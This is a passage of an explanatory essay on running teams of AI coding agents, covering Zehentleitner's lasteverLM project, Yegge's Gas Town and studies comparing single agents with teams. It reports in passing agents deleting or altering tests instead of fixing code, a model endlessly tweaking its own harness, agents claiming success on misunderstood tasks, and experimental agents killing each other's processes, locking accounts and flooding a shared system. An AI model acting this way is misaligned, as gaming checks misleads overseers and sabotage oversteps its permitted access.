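Unlike Groth, Oliver Zehentleitner, a programmer in Vienna, counts his hours in *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (2026), which makes his account more useful for McKenzie's argument about managing. He had seven agents build lasteverLM, an application that answers questions about a user's documents and cites the passages it relies on. Six agents were each responsible for one part of the code. The seventh, the head agent, coordinated them, reviewed and merged their pull requests, and handled releases. Zehentleitner talked mostly to the head agent, in the Claude desktop app, while the agents ran in terminal sessions on a Linux machine.

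About 78 hours passed between the first commit and the handover. Zehentleitner spent 20 to 24 of them on planning, decisions, feedback and testing, and the transcripts record 138.5 hours of agent activity. The result was roughly 81,000 lines of code in more than 650 merged pull requests.

On average, fewer than two of the seven agents were working at any moment during the 78 hours. They presumably spent the rest of the time waiting for him, for each other or for something to do. Each hour of agent work took about nine or ten minutes of his time. At that rate, one person working without a break could keep about six agents busy. If each agent got half as much done in an hour as he would, as in the invented example earlier, he would finish about three times as much as by coding alone. The real figure could be higher, because he would have needed to do some of the planning and testing anyway,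 or lower, if the agents were slower than that or produced code he'll have to fix later.

Six is at least twice the two or three terminals McKenzie could manage, but much closer to Anthropic's three to five than to a hundred. Zehentleitner's 20 to 24 hours over three and a quarter days come to six or seven hours a day, a normal working day. The agents got more done in that time, but they didn't free up much of it for him.

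He found bugs the agents had missed by going through the application himself. They included a chart built from documents he had deselected, an audio file that reported only the length of its first segment, and paragraphs in reports that had skipped verification without warning. Each bug became another test, and the code had 208 test files by the end. He also had to fix how the agents worked together, because their changes conflicted in shared files and a change to the web page could go live before the server code it depended on.

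He kept some decisions for himself. Agents needed his approval to read or change real users' data. He had to give it in the session doing the work, and another agent's word that he had approved didn't count. Once, the head agent asked another agent for something that needed this approval, and the other agent refused because it was missing. Rules like this are sensible, but each one adds to the work that only the person can do.

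### Does an orchestrator remove the work of coordination?

Kent Beck, in *Genie Lessons*, argues that it's a mistake to offer programmers agents at all. Beck is best known for extreme programming, a method built on short cycles and constant testing. He thinks swarms of agents are supposed to automate coding but often shift coordination from the system to the engineer. An engineer wants to describe a result and hear whether it's feasible and what it would cost, and deciding which agent does what is extra work.

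This describes Groth's life before September very well. It also applies to agent teams when the user has to nudge a teammate that hasn't marked a task as done, or tell the lead to wait. Beck and McKenzie agree here more than their titles suggest. McKenzie complains that the products aren't good yet, and Beck explains what is wrong with them.

But an orchestrator addresses much of the objection. If it is competent, the user can mostly forget that there is a team of agents. McKenzie texts a manager process when he wants more agents. Groth gives each agent responsibility for an outcome, which is close to what Beck asks for. Zehentleitner writes that he "did not have to remember which session owned which problem", and that it felt like working with one agent.

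Somebody still has to design the team. Groth wrote down a method and revised it, Zehentleitner fixed his release tools after each collision, and McKenzie tells Grimm how to batch small fixes and whom to send them to. McKenzie enjoys this work, which probably affects his view of how much effort it takes. It may be worth the effort for someone with months of work to hand out, and a waste of time for a programmer with two bugs to fix. Projects should reduce the effort, since it comes with a ready-made coordinator. AlphaSignal's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Code Projects to Run Parallel AI Workers Hands-Free* describes an update in which the coordinator also reports on its threads without the user asking.

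The tools do less to meet Beck's other wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly advertise ways to start, track and message agents. A user who asks for a new feature still has little idea beforehand what it will cost, though Anthropic's *What are projects?* mentions that running several threads at once uses up a subscription faster. Beck also thinks the real frontier is several people working with AI together in real time, whereas Groth and Zehentleitner each worked alone. Anthropic now lets Projects users share a thread with others, but the others can only read it.

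Even with a perfect coordinator, someone would still be responsible for the result. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that if machines can't be accountable, people have to be able to understand what machines produce, and he too calls himself the bottleneck. The companies have started to sell ways to avoid that bottleneck. The day before McKenzie's essay, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which reviews pull requests, fixes them and approves those that a team's policy allows. Addy Osmani, who writes about software engineering, would rather stop production when human review falls behind. Under that rule, a programmer could still start a hundred agents in a minute, but most of them would soon have to wait for review.

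## Gas Town and the case for fewer agents

Steve Yegge released Gas Town, one of the experiments McKenzie links to, on 1 January 2026. It is an open-source orchestrator that gives coding agents fixed jobs, such as handing out work, writing code and merging it. By August he had abandoned it. In October the programmer Stanislav Zmiev called such arrangements obsolete, and Anthropic advised business customers to consider folding their subagents back into one agent. Yegge now runs more agents than he did with Gas Town, however, so these events don't all show programmers trying many agents and finding that one was enough.

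### How Gas Town worked

Gas Town was Yegge's fourth orchestrator in five months. In *The Future of Coding Agents*, Yegge (2026) recalls that in August 2025 he was running five to ten copies of a coding agent called Amp and wanted them to help him with the job. His first attempt used Temporal, a heavy-duty system for running workflows, which proved cumbersome because he had to chop tasks very small before agents would follow them reliably. The second tried to improve each agent. By the third, in November, he "had given up on quality and switched my focus to quantity". He named it after Mad Max because at first everyone in it seemed to be fighting to get their work done. In late December he rewrote it in another programming language and redesigned it three or four times, because the agents kept guessing wrong about their roles and where files were.

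A user called vessenes spent about 15 hours with an early version and listed the roles in *Welcome to Gas Town*, a discussion that gmays started on Hacker News:

- The mayor is in overall charge.
- The deacon runs operations.
- The witness keeps track of what has really happened.
- The refinery is the single point where changes get merged.
- The coders, which are numerous, write code that the system can easily throw away. Yegge calls the short-lived ones polecats.

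Klabnik points out in *How to think about Gas Town* that the ideas beneath the odd names come from Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges. An Erlang program consists of many small processes with mailboxes, and supervisors restart any process that crashes. This works well partly because a crash is easy to detect. An agent that has misunderstood its task carries on and reports success instead of crashing, so its supervisor has to evaluate the work, and in Gas Town the supervisor is another language model. *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town* describes a system with no logic in ordinary code, where every decision uses tokens.

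An agent loses its context when its session ends, so Gas Town keeps its record of work in Beads, a task tracker that Yegge introduced in October 2025. As in Anthropic's agent teams, one task can depend on others. Suppose a user wants to export invoices from an accounting program, and the mayor records four tasks: choose a file format, write the exporter, write the page with the export button, and test everything together. Only the first is ready at the start. When an agent closes it, the exporter and the page become ready, and two agents can work on them at the same time. If one of those agents fails partway through, its task stays open and a new agent can take over. This job never has work for more than two agents, however many the user starts.

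Beads has more than 100 subcommands, which Yegge designed by watching what agents tried to type. When an agent made up a command, he added it. Yegge said that agents' guesses were now nearly always correct, in a remark that Willison reposted in January. For messages, he borrowed from another programmer, Jeffrey Emanuel, who had found that agents with both a mail system and Beads divide up work without special training.

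The refinery dealt with a problem that every group of coders has. Suppose one agent renames a function from "price" to "unit_price" while another adds a new page that uses "price". The changes touch different lines and each passes the tests on its own, but together they break the program. The usual remedy is to merge one change at a time, testing each against the latest code. This is safe but slow. If the tests take five minutes, a single queue can merge 12 changes an hour. If thirty coders each finish one change an hour, the queue grows by 18 changes an hour and reaches 144 after an eight-hour day. Testing changes in batches speeds this up until a batch fails.

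People have the same trouble when their agents are fast enough. Yegge and his co-author Gene Kim spoke to one large company whose merge conflicts were so bad that it settled on one engineer per code base, more or less giving up on coordination.

### Early output

Three days after the release, Yegge called Gas Town fast, fun and "definitely sloppy". It needed a lot of steering, and he sometimes had to push it to finish. Gas Town and Beads already totalled nearly half a million lines of code, although he had tried to keep both small. On 13 January he reported, in *Stories by Steve Yegge on Medium*, that he had merged more than 100 pull requests from nearly 50 contributors in 12 days. They added 44,000 lines of code that no human had looked at. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would have taken about 150 hours.

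These figures show that the project was popular and that its contributors could generate code very quickly. They provide little evidence that anyone needed the code and don't show how often it worked. A commenter in throwawayHMM19's thread *Stevey's Birthday Blog* (2026) liked the idea of supervisors but thought Gas Town lacked proper quality control. Agents would often change or delete a test instead of fixing the code. They also kept reinventing things the program already had, since no context window could hold all of it. This duplication probably gets worse with more agents, because each can add its own version of the same function before it finds the others.

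Gas Town reached version 1.0 on 3 April. Three weeks later Yegge announced Gas City, a complete rewrite as a kit for building one's own orchestrators. Yegge writes in *Welcome to Gas City* (2026) that he had moved all his work to Gas City by May.

### Why Yegge gave it up

In January, Yegge had expected better models to fix Gas Town without any effort from him. He had some reason to expect this, because the Python version had gone from a struggle to "super smooth, overnight" when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. He predicted that models would play their roles naturally by the middle of the year.

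In his August essay *The Shape of Things to Come*, Yegge (2026) writes that Gas Town worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6 and "fell apart at the seams with Opus 4.7". The new model had a habit he calls "just two more things". It always had something else to adjust in Gas Town and was never ready for real work. Later versions of Opus did the same, and he gave up on Gas Town. Willison (2026) reposted the verdict on 4 August.

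In the same passage, Yegge admits that he only ever used Gas Town to build Gas Town. In January he had promised posts about using it for real work. Having only this one project makes the failure harder to interpret, because adjusting Gas Town was the assigned work, and an agent that couldn't stop adjusting it was doing that work to excess. An agent fixing someone's invoices would have had a clearer stopping point. Yegge says there were other problems but doesn't list them.

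The habit might have annoyed the user of a single agent just as much. It probably does more harm in a team, because nobody is watching each agent to tell it to stop, and every adjustment changes the tool all the other agents are using.

Yegge's new harness, Wheelhouse, runs many more agents than Gas Town did, in what he considers a far more organised way. He describes it as "strangely Gas Town shaped". He keeps it private because he has given up on reusable harnesses. He now thinks a harness has to be part of the application it works on, and that companies selling general ones will go broke. He also expects CI/CD, the usual practice of automatically testing and releasing each change, to be dead within a year, and has already replaced it in his own work.

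He uses Wheelhouse on Wyvern, an online game he began writing in 1996. By his account, Claude Fable has finished more than half of a backlog that he estimates at 100 years of work. He gives most of the credit to the model, because Opus couldn't understand the game's code and Fable can. As in Groth's case, the harness and the model both changed, so nobody knows how much of the backlog one Fable agent would have finished.

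His forecast about reusable harnesses seems too strong. He pays part of his token bills by teaching companies his techniques for six-figure fees, which gives him a reason to think every company needs its own harness. He also still recommends building them on Beads, which anybody can install. He seems to have given up on shared roles and routines but not on a shared record of the work.

### Better models and fewer instructions

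In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, Zmiev (2026) argues that each new model makes the workflows built around the last one useless. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, one of Sutton's examples, most researchers had spent years encoding what people know about the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching a vast number of positions.

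According to Zmiev, new models have made one workflow after another unnecessary. Models that reason before they answer ended the need for elaborate prompting tricks. GPT-5.4 could keep track of a long list of tasks on its own, so programmers no longer needed special planning modes or scripts that keep restarting an agent on the same job. Claude Fable 5 made good decisions but cost too much for everyday use, so people had a cheaper model do the work and refer uncertain decisions to Fable. Opus 5.5 then made decisions about as well for a fraction of the price, which made that arrangement pointless. Zmiev complains that programmers keep using such workflows for months after they stop helping.

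He cites Dan Luu, who had agents write a version of Zstd, a compression program, and tried 26 testing instructions and several popular sets of ready-made advice. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average. He also cites Kun Chen, who found that agents did worse when he told them to write tests before code, a practice Kent Beck made famous, and results from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, where a nearly bare harness did as well as or better than Claude Code and Codex's command-line tool.

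This evidence supports giving an agent fewer instructions, but it doesn't bear on how many agents to use, because each test compares one set of instructions or harness with another. Zmiev's boldest claim is that a short, naive prompt to Claude Code with Opus 5.5 will do significantly better than every AI factory, meaning a fixed system of agents and checks that turns requests into software, but he reports no test of this. He links to Anthropic's article on subagents, which is mainly about agents that businesses build to serve their customers. He exempts people who run small models on their own computers, for whom he thinks many of the old workflows still make sense.

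The chess example could also support McKenzie. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, ran on hundreds of chess chips that searched different positions at the same time. A hundred coding agents also use more computation, and Sutton's lesson would mostly be an argument against deciding in advance which agent is the mayor. The comparison is limited because the parts of a program depend on one another, whereas chess positions can be searched separately.

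The research group Epoch AI expected something like this in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. The group noted that developers often coordinated agents by hardcoding a role for each, and thought the benefits of working in parallel would become too large to ignore as tasks got longer. If companies train models to cooperate, the hardcoded roles could disappear while the number of agents keeps growing.

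Some instructions will also still be needed however capable models become. Davis (2026), in *The Humanoid Lesson*, goes further than Zmiev and doubts that AI will leave any software unreplaced. But he thinks AIs will continue to find it as hard as people do to get at "tribal knowledge", the things an organisation's staff know but have never written down. Much of what McKenzie tells Grimm is of this kind. However intelligent a model is, it can't work out that he wants the Pacific time in brackets unless somebody tells it or it can watch him for a while.

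### What gets lost between agents

Graham Neubig argued for single agents in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, written when GPT-4o was still a leading model. He draws on his work on OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents. His example of a multi-agent system is CodeR, which uses five agents to fix bugs. A manager writes the plan, a second agent reproduces the bug, a third finds the files responsible, a fourth edits them, and a fifth checks whether the bug is gone.

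Neubig's first objection is that the bug may not fit the plan. If the checking agent needs to search for other relevant files, it can't, because only the third agent has search tools. His second is that agents pass on summaries. The third agent might read twenty files and report one, and the fourth then edits that file without any information from the other nineteen. He also thinks five prompts, or five separate code bases, are harder to maintain than one.

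He proposed giving one agent all the tools and a single prompt made by joining all the prompts end to end. He admitted that long prompts cost more and can distract a model. He would still use several agents when one has access to privileged information or when they act for different people.

In Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), Diane Sarkis describes a way to avoid the long prompt. The agent is given only a short description of each tool and each skill (a set of instructions for one kind of task), and loads the full text when it needs it. In comparisons across several companies, a single agent with skills frequently gave better results than one enormous prompt or a set of subagents, and was often cheaper and faster. One company that served its customers with about a dozen specialist subagents struggled to make them sound like the same company.

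Many of the problems in the longer list in Anthropic's *Building agents* seem to come from how companies divide work among teams. Each team ships its own subagent, until the company has hundreds that overlap and have no particular owner. Teams also keep adding sentences to the shared instructions until they contradict one another, which Sarkis calls "the Frankenprompt". Nobody measures the whole system because each team measures only its own part. One customer found that a single agent ran about twice as fast as its multiagent system.

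That last result is the reverse of what McKenzie wants from many agents, probably because the work is different. A customer is waiting for an answer, so every handover between agents adds to the delay. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's design for shopping agents, gives the example of a return, which may require the order history, the current basket and the product catalogue. Separate subagents would each have to fetch the same data or pass it back and forth. A programmer with four unrelated bugs can have agents work on them in parallel.

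Anthropic's evidence is thin for such broad advice. The article doesn't name the customers, and "frequently" allows for many cases in which subagents did better. It also promotes the company's migration kit. It does report a failure, according to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary. One customer-support system got faster after its agents were merged, but the main agent began answering a question about a delivery date itself instead of looking it up, as the shipping specialist had done. The check had depended on having a separate specialist, and nobody had written it down as a rule. In another example the damage appeared in only one of two runs, so a company that tested once could easily have missed it.

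KIberblick also mentions that Anthropic cut Claude Code's standing instructions by more than 80% for its newer models. This fits Zmiev's argument better than anything else in the article, because Anthropic made the cut in a coding product it depends on.

Anthropic uses subagents only when work can run in parallel in fresh context windows, when one agent measurably gets worse as its context fills up, or when one agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. KIberblick adds its advice to divide the work between independent lines of research, between parts of a program with a clean boundary, or between the agent that did a job and a checker that is deliberately not told how it was done. These cases are common in programming. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (April 2026) describes a programmer who is adding a feature to a large code base and keeps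 needing side tasks, such as tracing how an existing service handles logins. A subagent can read thirty files and return a paragraph, leaving the main agent's context window free for the feature.

### How far the arguments reach Grimm

These arguments apply most strongly to a pipeline like CodeR's, which sends every bug through the same stages whether or not they suit it. Gas Town was more flexible, since it could start as many coders as a job needed, but it still had its mayor, deacon and witness when there was little for them to do. Grimm, as McKenzie describes it, has a manager process and otherwise adds agents when someone asks. Each agent is a complete Claude and can take on a whole job. When a better model arrives, users can give each agent a bigger job or start fewer agents, without redesigning a pipeline.

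Better models might even strengthen McKenzie's case. If the next model makes better decisions, so that each agent needs three minutes of attention an hour instead of the six in the earlier example, one person can manage twenty agents instead of ten. Zmiev's observation that newer models need fewer guardrails also supports this. The extra agents are useful only if there are twenty separate jobs worth doing.

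Neubig's point about lost context does apply to Grimm, because a message from one Claude to another is still a summary. Agents lose nothing by this when they work on unrelated bugs, but they may lose a lot when each builds half of the same feature. Letting users add agents in seconds also makes it easier to split work that one agent should have done.

The Frankenprompt is a more specific danger. If each of the fund's 30 or so employees added one lasting instruction a week to a shared set, Grimm would have about 1,500 after a year, and some would conflict. McKenzie's instruction to batch small fixes is sensible by itself, but it would conflict with a colleague's request for trading fixes to go in immediately. A person who wrote both would know which should take priority, but the agents would have to guess. Keeping each user's preferences separate would avoid many of these conflicts, though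 not where people share code and reviewers.

Because Grimm's agents can write their own instruction documents, a model that behaves like Opus 4.7 would also have plenty to adjust. The fund could protect itself with fairly little effort by trying each new model on a few ordinary jobs before switching all the agents over, and checking whether it finishes the jobs or starts improving Grimm instead.

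## Experiments comparing one agent with several

Running an "almost arbitrarily high" number of agents, as McKenzie describes, is only useful if the later ones add something. Since late 2025, several research groups have tested this by giving the same work to one agent and to a team. In the test closest to ordinary use, teams built slightly better programs for about three times the cost. Teams did far worse in experiments where agents changed the same code without a shared plan.

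### Limits on any team

Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, applies to any job that only partly divides. If n workers can share out a fraction p of the job and the rest has to happen in sequence, the speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose one agent would need ten hours to build a feature, and a team of agents can split 80% of that work. The other two hours, spent settling the design and joining the parts, stay the same however many agents there are. Ten agents do the remaining eight hours' work in 48 minutes, so the job takes 2.8 hours, which is 3.6 times as fast. A hundred agents cut the 48 minutes to about five, for a speed-up of 4.8. The total can't fall below two hours, so the speed-up never exceeds 5.

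Amdahl's law applies to a single job of a fixed size. Someone with a hundred unrelated bugs has a hundred jobs, and McKenzie's claim is much stronger in that case. But if the same person has to approve every fix, the approvals can't be split up. If they make up 5% of the work, adding agents can make the whole at most 20 times faster.

Amdahl's law also leaves out the time agents lose by working together. Each of n agents could get in the way of n − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred. Frederick Brooks made this calculation famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where he argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Suppose each pair delays the ten-hour job by a twentieth of one percent (18 seconds), an invented figure. The fastest team then has about 12 agents and works 3.3 times as fast as one agent,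 while a hundred agents take more than two and a half times as long as one.

If one of the hundred agents manages and the rest talk only to it, the number of channels falls from 4,950 to 99. At 18 seconds per channel, the team is then nearly four times as fast as a single agent.

The drawback is the lost detail that Neubig warned about. An agent that reports a 100,000-token conversation to the manager in 300 tokens has to guess which details matter to other agents whose work it hasn't seen. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss part of an unavoidable "coordination tax".

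Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the best team size by having between 1 and 32 agents build web applications with Kimi K2. Tokens *per agent* were lowest with about eight agents, which they call the optimum. That is an odd thing to minimise, because if one agent needs 100,000 tokens to build an application and eight need 400,000, the tokens per agent halve while the total quadruples. In their experiment the total kept rising as the team grew, and they didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications.

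### The same budget for one agent and several

Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same budget in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Some teams had an orchestrator, some debated as equals, and some combined the two. In others, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers at the end. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are more than a year old.

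On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely. Teams with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher on financial analysis, where one agent could follow the news while another read company filings. On planning tasks set in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. A single agent would look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. A team would have one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could easily have done both.

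Teams did slightly worse than single agents at programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, single agents fixed 52.2% on average, and the four kinds of team fixed between 44.4% and 51.1%. Each combination was tried on only 20 bugs, so its score could easily be off by 20 percentage points, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues concluded that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If that were generally true, McKenzie's case would weaken as models improve. But the whole team's budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt. A coding agent can use that many reading one long file, so messages between agents took up a far larger share of the budget than they would in a real project.

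*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on much longer jobs. The agents had to build whole programs or libraries and were scored by the share of hidden tests their code passed. Each agent either worked alone or was allowed to run up to 20 subagents at once and decide how to use them. The tasks were a random sample from two benchmarks. NL2Repo supplies only a written specification of a Python library, while ProgramBench also supplies a working copy of the program to rebuild.

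| Model | Benchmark | Score alone (%) | Score with subagents (%) | Cost relative to one agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | NL2Repo | 67.7 | 70.6 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ProgramBench | 76.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | ProgramBench | 69.5 | 71.0 | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | ProgramBench | 79.5 | 84.2 | 2.6 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ProgramBench (10 tasks) | 90.7 | 95.5 | 3.1 times |

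These gains are small, and two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about seven points on average. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from a single program. For the same money, GPT-5.6 Sol did as well or better alone. On ten NL2Repo tasks, Opus 5.5 did slightly worse with subagents, because of one task where they left out code that the tests needed.

Still, Opus 5.5 improved on ProgramBench starting from 90.7%, so the 45% threshold doesn't hold when the team can spend more. The two studies roughly agree that extra agents are hard to justify if the same money could go to a single agent. Neither study tested Claude Fable.

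Subagents didn't save much time either. GPT-5.6 Sol typically started seven to ten of them, but on ProgramBench it took about 40 minutes with or without them. ProgramBench's hidden tests run the whole program, so none pass until the file connecting the parts exists, and the agent wrote that file later when it had subagents to manage. On NL2Repo, where the tests check each part separately, the average run time fell from 26.6 minutes to 19.3. By Amdahl's law, eight agents would produce that speedup if a little under a third of the work could be split among them. The true share may be larger, because the subagents also did extra checking.

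Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives a wider range, with multi-agent systems typically using 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent, partly because several agents read the same material.

### Why subagents helped

Lyu and colleagues then looked at 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, where subagents had helped more. Subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points, but much of that gain had little to do with teamwork. The lone agent tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed, even if many hidden tests still failed. Adding one sentence that told it to try out the original program thoroughly before writing anything raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by about 50%, while subagents had nearly quadrupled the cost.

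Subagents help newer models less. On atlas, a database tool, a lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests, and subagents raised that to 77%. A lone GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 88%, and subagents added only two points. Across the 16 tasks, the average gain from subagents was 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol, and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

A fresh context window also helps, and every subagent starts with one. Lyu and colleagues let single agents work on three hard programs for 8 to 12 hours, until progress slowed. They then compared continuing the same conversation with starting an empty one every three hours. The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons. In one, the old session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it had gained no tests, while fresh sessions gained 10 to 20 within half an hour.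 The final scores were close in the other five comparisons, though. A person with one agent can also get the same benefit by opening a new conversation.

The third difference was how the code was organised. On delta, which displays the differences between two files, a lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines of its code in one file, while the team split its code across 22. The team did clearly better, even at the same cost. The researchers suspect that separate files helped, but they had only one such run per setup and didn't test the idea directly.

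Searching is the best case for a large team, because an agent that finds nothing doesn't break anyone else's work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview looked for security holes in 15 open-source projects, and could discuss their findings on a forum and review each other's claims. They found 266 holes using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each searching its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

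About half of the 266 holes the communicating agents found were in places where the independent agents had no instructions to look, so the totals alone don't show that communication helped. In the places both methods covered, they found about the same number of holes per token. They had only 12 holes in common, so it may be worth using both.

### Agents that change the same code

Suppose one programmer wants a list sorted without regard to capitalization, and another wants an option to sort it in reverse. They give their requests to separate agents, and both agents replace the same line. Each version works by itself, but Git, the usual tool for merging code, can't combine them.

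Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 pairs of requests around such problems. In some pairs the natural solutions clash, as in the sorting example. In others the agents have to agree on how their parts connect, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the pairs, with these success rates:

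| Who did the work | Clashing requests (%) | Connecting requests (%) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| An orchestrator with a subagent for each request | 58 | 77 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20 | 63 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |

The orchestrator's result gives McKenzie's view some support. When one person gives all the work to a manager process, the manager has both requests, and Opus 4.8 lost little by delegating them. Three cheaper models lost more, falling on average from 60% to 46% on clashing requests. The bottom rows are closer to what could happen at the hedge fund if two employees' agents changed the same code without a manager that had both requests. The experiments don't measure how often that happens, because the researchers chose requests that were bound to interfere.

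Messages helped surprisingly little. The agents mostly discussed the right things, but they left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit. This is partly because agents in this setup had to remember to check for messages, whereas Claude Code delivers them automatically.

Automatic delivery doesn't solve the problem by itself, however. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test with 652 pairs of features, already used it. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent building both features. Messages reduced merge conflicts but made no significant difference to success. In one case, two agents carefully agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

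The researchers reviewed 50 of the failures. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced its plans and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and the remaining 26% were communication breakdowns, such as an unanswered question. An agent working in its own copy of the code can't check what its partner has done, so it has to rely on its partner's reports.

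The success rate on 46 tasks fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected, since each extra agent presumably brought another feature that could fail. But if every agent failed independently at the rate implied by the results for pairs, four would succeed 47% of the time. The further drop to 30.0% probably comes from agents interfering with each other.

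The newer study suggests that models have become better at discussing the right problem but still often fail to act on the discussion in time. Agreeing on who owns the disputed code seems to help most. When Mediratta and colleagues showed each agent its partner's request, 85% of the conversations about clashing requests assigned an owner. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one.

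Agents can also pass mistakes to one another. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed group discussions on tasks including coding and medical questions. Many of the errors appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers, and groups sometimes suppressed a correct minority view. An orchestrator that checks the work can help. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiplied 17.2-fold among agents that worked without communicating and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. Those figures measure the extra work that errors caused. Teams got tasks wrong only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

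Multiagent systems sometimes fail because of how people designed them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, summarises *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues. They examined seven multiagent systems on more than 200 tasks and often found little gain over a single agent. They traced about 42% of failures to the design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop, and about 37% to misunderstandings between agents. The study used older models, but better models would still need to be told when to stop.

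### Ten to eighty agents

Two agents are far fewer than Grimm's hundred. The closest public test is another Anthropic experiment, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code base. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because their agents avoided working in the same files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and still merged most of their work.

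Newer models have become much better at combining their changes, but all the games were still bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. The experiment had no single-agent version for comparison, so it can't show whether one agent would have done better. It does show that agents can have a high rate of merged pull requests and still make a product nobody would want.

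Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch (a separate line of changes) called "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. On a shared devbox, this behavior would make the queue for the test suite even longer.

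Agents with incompatible instructions can sabotage each other. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same server program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and began killing each other's programs and locking each other's accounts. Claude Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98% of its runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Two employees could cause a milder version of this conflict by giving their agents contradictory tasks and leaving them unsupervised.

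### How Intent tries to reduce the losses

Clement Pang, a co-founder of the software company Wavefront, has spent six months building Intent, an open-source orchestrator that runs Claude Code, Codex and other agents. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) summarises a talk in which Pang described what he had learned, with the warning that tips about AI go out of date quickly. The summary contains no measurements, but several of Pang's remedies fit the problems in the experiments.

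Pang gives his agents a specification that lives outside any context window, where they can all read, search and edit it. If one agent needs a dictionary and another plans to return a list, they can agree on one there before either writes any code. But when Mediratta and colleagues let agents working in turn see each other's past edits, one agent overwrote the other's work in 30% of handovers, up from 15%. The agents often mistook their partner's edits for failed attempts at their own task. A specification should cause less of this confusion than a record of edits, because it explains what the code is supposed to do.

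Intent also keeps a graph of tasks. Like Beads and Anthropic's agent teams, it records which tasks have to wait for others, but it also marks which tasks conflict, so an orchestrator could avoid starting both sorting requests at once. When an agent finishes a task, Intent gives it a hint about any tasks that are now unlocked, because models often treat the work as done and stop early. GPT-5.6 Sol also did this on the hard ProgramBench tasks.

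Pang's code reviewers never see the discussion that led to the code, so they can't simply go along with the group's answer. He finds that they regularly spot an option the original agent hadn't considered. Intent also lets an agent retire when its context window fills up, after sharing what it knows with a new agent. This resembles the fresh sessions that helped single agents, except that the new agent gets a briefing. The briefing saves it from rediscovering everything, but might also pass on a fixation like the one with syntax highlighting.

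A more common remedy is to keep agents apart. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani recommends giving each agent its own working copy of the code and showing it only the files it owns. This stops agents from overwriting each other's changes while they work, but it postpones conflicts until the merge. The pairs of agents in *CooperBench* also had separate copies. Somebody still has to divide the files sensibly, which isn't possible for a feature that touches all of them.

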